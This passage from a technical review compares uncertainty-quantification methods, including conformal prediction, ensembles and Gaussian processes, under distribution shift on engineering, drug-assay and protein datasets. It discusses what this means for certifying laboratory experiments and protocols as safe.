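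Decision trees fail because they predict a constant beyond the last value in their training data. In the heating data, models trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25% predicted the heating load at 40%, where the observed average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. The ensemble continued the trend to 24.5, while the Gaussian process reverted towards its prior, predicting 21.9. The intervals of the tree-based methods covered only 2% to 4% of the true values. If a high load were dangerous, most of these misses would be on the dangerous side. Conformal calibration barely helped because it measures errors in the region where the trees were accurate.

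The ensemble came closest here because the trend happened to continue. If a reactor's temperature started to climb faster, a straight-line extrapolation would also be too low.

### Refusing to answer

Weighted conformal prediction can return an infinite interval, which amounts to refusing the case. The table shows how often this happened and how often the finite intervals contained the true value.

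| Dataset | Refused, mild shift | Covered, mild shift | Refused, hard shift | Covered, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Buildings | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Power station | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yachts | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Ship turbine | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Street sensor | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

The average refusal rate under hard shift was 85%, and on the five datasets that required extrapolation it was 98%. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response, because the calibration data contain no information about such cases. But if a laboratory is looking for better settings than any in its records, the certifier would refuse nearly every experiment of interest.

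A method that refuses many cases can still be unreliable on the ones it answers. On the concrete data, the method answered about eight cases per repetition, and a third of the true values fell outside their intervals. On the jet-engine and street-sensor data, coverage was good but not guaranteed, because weights based on the inputs can't correct for a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs.

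The refusals under mild shift come mostly from a shortage of relevant calibration cases. Suppose a laboratory has 100 calibration runs, 10 with a weight of 6 and 90 with a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, or about 29. A new run with a weight of 6 makes up 5.4% of the total weight, including its own. Because this exceeds α = 5%, its interval is infinite, although 19 equally weighted runs would have given a finite one. In the benchmark, the method refused at most 1% of cases on datasets with an effective sample size above 120, but 76% on the yacht dataset, which had an effective sample size of 7.

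Better weights would not have reduced the share of cases the method refused. For six of the datasets, the researchers had created the mild shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights. The method refused 28% of cases with the exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

### Calibration runs that are too similar to the training runs

The jet-engine data also showed that splitting data incorrectly can make conformal prediction unreliable, even without distribution shift. Each engine contributes many measurements. If these are split at random between training and calibration, most calibration measurements come from engines in the training set, so the model's errors on them are smaller than on new engines. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower with a random split than when each engine's measurements were kept together, and up to 12 points lower in the worst stage of engine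 life. The intervals were also 10% to 30% narrower, which made the model look better.

A chemistry laboratory would make the same mistake if it split repeated runs of one recipe, or close variants of one molecule, between the training and calibration sets.

### Drug assays over time

Li and colleagues' survey of molecular prediction describes several ways to split molecular data into training and test sets. With a random split, the training set usually contains molecules similar to those in the test set. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same core ring structure in the same set. A time split uses earlier measurements for training and later ones for testing, which most closely resembles how a drug project uses its models.

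Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, split a pharmaceutical company's internal test results by time. The results came from 15 assays (standard laboratory tests), each covering about 5,000 to 92,000 compounds. The researchers divided each assay's history into five periods, trained models on the first one, two or three, tuned them on the next period and tested them on the one after that.

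Seven of the assays measured whether compounds acted on a particular project's target. Their results changed a lot over time as chemists moved from one family of molecules to another. In one assay, the share of active compounds was 30% in the first period, 72% in the second and 8% in the last. The other eight assays measured general properties such as solubility, and their results shifted less. One of these, hERG, is a safety test for whether a compound blocks a potassium channel in the heart.

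The models predicted the probability that a compound had the desired property. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten equal groups and compared the average probability in each group with the actual share of desirable compounds. With three training periods, either an ensemble of 25 networks or a mean-field Bayesian network had the best calibration on seven of the eight general assays. The additional networks helped least on the project assays, where the shift was largest. The ensemble was among the best on six of those seven assays, but a single ordinary network matched it on five.

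The Bayesian network sometimes failed badly on the project assays. On one, it scored a random active compound above a random inactive one only 29% of the time, much worse than guessing. The ensemble did so 80% of the time. The best method for an assay also tended to change from one period to the next, so a laboratory can't rely on one method for the whole project.

The drug study tested whether a correction fitted to familiar data would carry over to unfamiliar cases, which Lawal and colleagues did not test. It used two standard techniques to adjust the ensemble's probabilities to match results from the period before the test. At least one technique improved calibration on eight of the 15 assays. The benefit shrank as the test molecules became less similar to those used for the correction, and it vanished on the general assays with the largest shifts.

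Good average calibration would still not be enough to certify a compound. Suppose the safest tenth of compounds has a predicted risk of 0.5% and a true risk of 1.5%. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average calibration error, although the true risk is three times the predicted risk. The ensemble's ranking of compounds was also modest. On the heart-channel assay, it scored a random acceptable compound above a random unacceptable one 74% of the time.

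Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, studied molecules selected by their predictions, as in a search. Their program makes every chemically valid small change to a molecule and keeps the ten variants with the largest predicted change in a property. These variants may be selected only because the model's predictions for them are wrong. Discarding the most uncertain ones substantially reduced both the average and the largest error, and an ensemble of networks that also predict their own noise worked best. This supports using ensembles to rank proposals, but not to certify them.

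### Proteins

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) compared seven methods on eight tasks. The data were 8,733 variants of a protein that binds antibodies, about 284,000 variants of a virus shell, and 27,951 proteins with known heat stability. Some tasks split the data randomly into training and test sets. In the hardest tasks, models trained only on single mutations had to make predictions for proteins with several mutations, or models trained only on random variants had to make predictions for designed proteins.

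No method was best throughout. Ensembles were often the most accurate of the neural networks but also among the worst calibrated. One likely reason for the poor calibration is that σ included only the disagreement between the five networks, not the noise. Gaussian processes and a Bayesian linear model were often better calibrated, though the Gaussian process needed too much memory for the virus data. A network that was Bayesian only in its last layer often gave narrow intervals with low coverage. Evidential networks, which output a measure of how much evidence supports each prediction, often had high coverage and wide intervals.

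On the hardest tasks, most methods' uncertainty estimates had almost no correlation with actual error. So the ensemble's useful ranking on the engineering data is no reason to expect the same for proteins.

Greenman and colleagues also replayed searches for the 100 best proteins on the recorded data, starting each search with a tenth of the training proteins. Rules that took uncertainty into account usually beat random choice but never beat picking the highest predictions. In separate tests aimed at improving the model, better uncertainty scores did not reliably go with larger gains in accuracy. Searches on these problems apparently don't need σ, although a certifier still does.

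A later benchmark, *ImmUQBench* (Qayyum, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026), tested models that predict whether a protein provokes an immune response. It used 7,216 labelled proteins from viruses, bacteria and human tumours, training models on one source and testing them on the others. Ensembles and evidential networks were the most consistently well calibrated under this shift, and ordinary networks were almost always worse than the methods that estimate uncertainty. The ensemble had an advantage over the usual kind because each of its five members received its input from a different protein language model.

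When trained and tested on viruses, the evidential network had an average calibration error of 14%, compared with 3% for an ordinary network, so it would have looked like a poor choice before the shift. Yet it was among the best calibrated when the virus-trained models were tested on bacteria. Low confidence on all data could produce this pattern. A model that is always 75% confident has a calibration error of 15 points when it is right 90% of the time and no error when its accuracy drops to 75%. A good score under shift may therefore mean only that the model's low confidence happened to match the difficulty of the new data.

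*CalPro* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) reports coverage for predicted errors in protein structures. Its conformal method also uses biological knowledge, such as which parts of a protein tend to be flexible. Lawal and colleagues likewise recommend using knowledge from outside the training data for extrapolation. When the test structures came from a different experimental technique, the method's coverage fell by less than 5%, compared with 15% to 25% for existing methods. The method's developers made this comparison themselves, so others need to confirm it.

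### Written protocols

A written laboratory protocol often has no measured safety margin for which a model could predict an interval. A language model can then only output a probability that the procedure will cause an incident, so the counterpart of interval coverage is calibration, which means that about 1% of the protocols assigned a 1% risk should cause an incident.

Counting correct answers on a test of laboratory hazards, such as LabSafety Bench, does not show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly, but one is 80% confident in every answer and the other is 99% confident. They get the same score, even though the second model's confidence implies an error rate of 1% and its actual error rate is 20%.

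Small risks are also hard to check. If a model assigns a 1% risk to each of 1,000 protocols, about 10 incidents would be consistent with that figure and 20 would cast serious doubt on it. If the stated risk is 0.05%, there will most likely be no incidents, and there could easily be none even if the true risk is twice as high. Seeing about 10 incidents would take 20,000 protocols. Nobody would run dangerous protocols to get these data, so a practical test has to use expert judgements instead. A model can be well calibrated to those judgements and still miss a hazard that the experts overlook.

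### From recorded data to a live search

The comparisons on engineering data, drugs and proteins all use existing results. These leave out experiments considered too dangerous to try, which are the most important ones for a certifier to reject. Most of the tests also score every case in a test set, while a search runs only the few that look best. Because the test set is fixed, it can't show whether a certifier would make the same mistake again after its first accident.

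Replaying a search on recorded data could answer some of these questions without risk. Greenman and colleagues counted how many of the best proteins each search found. They could also have set a minimum for some property and counted how many of the proteins each search chose fell below it. Replaying works best when the records include every possible candidate, as they do for the 8,192 fluorescent proteins that Fannjiang and colleagues used.

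A live comparison takes far more time and resources. Suppose 1% of the runs approved by one certifier are unsafe, and 2% of those approved by another. A laboratory would need about 2,300 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one run an hour, this would take more than six months, and about 70 of the runs would be unsafe. Researchers have therefore counted violations mainly in simulations or where failures do little harm, such as when a toy-sized race car touches a tyre or a generated sequence turns out to be infeasible.
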